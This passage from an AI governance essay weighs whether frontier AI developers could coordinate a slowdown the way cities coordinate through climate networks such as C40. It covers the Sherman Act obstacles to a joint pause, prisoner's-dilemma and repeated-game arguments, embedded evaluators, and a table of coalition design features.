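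The pace of AI development is also mixed, because the effect of a slowdown depends on how far behind the nearest developer outside it is. Amodei writes in his November essay, which StanislavKrym quotes, that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If every American developer stopped and Chinese developers continued at the same speed, the world would reach any given capability at most 6 to 12 months later. The delay could be longer if Chinese progress depends partly on copying American models. A one-year delay could still be valuable for safety research, but it would fall far short of a permanent limit.

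### Competition law

Companies that want to slow down together also face a legal obstacle that cities rarely meet. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons. Felstead argues that a court could put a coordinated pause in this category because it is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

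Safety might not be an acceptable defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument, since the Sherman Act already assumes that competition is good for the public. Felstead allows that a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never dealt with them.

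The legal risk depends on how companies arrange a pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer would pause work on it and other developers would pause work on similar models, until they had made them safe enough to resume. Felstead compares three ways of doing this:

- Each company decides for itself whether to pause. This carries little legal risk because the companies haven't agreed on anything, but each must trust its rivals to stop as well.
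- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, though one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.
- The companies commit to one another that they will pause. This carries the greatest risk.

Measures such as notifying rivals, verifying that they have stopped and penalising those that haven't would make a pause effective, but they are also evidence of an illegal agreement. AI companies therefore can't simply copy C40 and attach penalties to a promise to slow down.

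The lawsuit by the four subscribers shows how quickly the problem can arise. In his first essay on pacing, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes what followed. Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The subscribers sued on 18 September, seeking triple damages. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew what they were doing was risky, though they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

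Hua and Belfield had already described a tension between cooperation on AI safety and competition law in *AI & Antitrust* (2021). The law and policy site Just Security reports that employees of some leading developers often blame their lawyers' worries about antitrust for the lack of collaboration. The US government added to the uncertainty when it withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. The employees may overstate the obstacle, since their companies want more freedom and at least three of the companies went ahead without an exemption. Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

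The companies have little support for a broad exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they asked both Congress and federal regulators for one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Most of the competition experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the government. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. A bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would exempt only the sharing of threat information, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026).

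Competition law rarely constrains cities, because a council that decides what its kitchens buy or which buildings it permits is governing rather than trading. EU competition law applies to economic activity, which does not normally include the use of public powers. In the United States, a 1984 law protects local governments from antitrust damages, and courts often exempt cities that carry out a clear state policy. Rival companies that agreed on common terms for their customers, as C40's mayors did for data centre developers, would run a serious risk of breaking competition law.

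### The arguments for and against the analogy

Supporters can point out that frontier AI is a small and closely connected industry. Six companies signed the White House accord and agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, Mascellino reports. A group that size should find it easier to agree than the hundreds of cities in a climate network. Senior staff also share many worries, and could learn from one another much as city officials do. According to Fortune (2026), signatories of the *Pacing the Frontier* statement include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

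If Amodei is right that recruits reward responsible practices, companies have a reputational reason to act on what they learn. Cities that want to be seen as climate leaders act for a similar reason. A coalition can also have standards ready when legislators want them, as happened when California used the companies' safety frameworks.

Critics reply that agreeing about a danger does not mean being willing to give something up to avoid it. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. As Felstead points out, no company paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which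 each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. Barrett (1999) explains that when players face this situation only once, leaving them to make their own choices is fatal to the common good.

Supporters can answer that AI companies deal with each other repeatedly, so a company that cheats today can suffer for it later. If a company that secretly breaks a pause gains \$1 billion a month until the others find out, and then loses cooperation worth \$4 billion, cheating pays only if the company can hide it for more than four months. Embedded evaluators might notice within weeks, which would remove the temptation. Amodei's first essay proposed using such evaluators to make promises verifiable, and it cites the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks as a precedent.

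That precedent also supports the critics, because bank supervisors have legal authority, while a voluntary evaluator stays only as long as the company allows. The repeated-game argument also assumes that a party that cheats will still need the others' cooperation later. If AI systems become able to build better successors without human help, a lead of a few months might grow until no rival could catch up or retaliate. Nobody knows whether this would happen, but Amodei himself says AI has begun to speed up its own development, so the possibility is hard to dismiss.

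Amodei and Lifland disagree most about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small and that an extra year or two would help a great deal. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so an agreement between American companies can't be enough. Amodei also wants coordination with China, and in his November essay he welcomes a new hotline between the two countries for reporting incidents. Networks handle this kind of modest information exchange well, but it doesn't limit anyone's development.

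The critics are more convincing on slowing down or withholding models, where a company has the most to gain by defecting and outsiders can see the least of what it does. Supporters are more convincing on test methods, incident reports and disclosure, which cost less, do some good even if only some companies take part, and carry less legal risk.

### How to design an AI coalition

The comparison supports several features, though the evidence for most of them comes from cities alone.

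| Feature | Evidence from cities | Status for AI developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practical help with each promise | Tested: Krause found an effect for ICLEI, which gave members tasks and advice, but none for a mayors' pledge | Inference |
| Conditions of entry, with deadlines and a penalty for missing them | In use at C40, but nobody has measured the effect of its current rules | Partly tried: the Seoul commitments had a deadline but no penalty |
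| Outside measurement of members and non-members, starting before they join | In use: a Finnish state institute calculates every municipality's emissions | Inference, though Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators |
| A planned route into law | Tried: Britain made its voluntary standard for algorithm registers compulsory for central government | Tried: California built on voluntary safety frameworks, with unknown effects on safety |
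| Legal clearance in advance | Rarely necessary | Untested for a pause |
| A promise that takes effect only when every key developer has joined | No direct evidence | Inference from the theory of public goods |

Practical help has the best evidence behind it and should transfer most easily. A small developer that has promised to test for dangerous capabilities may lack the experts to do it, just as Offenbach needed help to count its emissions. A coalition could lend the developer a test and an expert to run it. Conditions of entry are less certain to work, because C40's penalties affect cities that value its help or prestige, and a leading AI company may not need either.

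Several of the Chamber's experts suggested seeking legal clearance through business review letters, in which the US Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. A letter could reassure cautious lawyers, but private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue.

A promise to stop only if every company joins addresses the least-careful-actor problem most directly, because no company would have to stop while a rival carried on. Treaties often work similarly, coming into force only after enough countries have ratified them. Between companies, though, it would be an explicit agreement among competitors to restrict output, which makes it the riskiest kind of promise under competition law. A legislature could impose the same condition without that problem, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. But it couldn't bind developers in other countries,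 so a pause that had to include them would need an agreement between governments.
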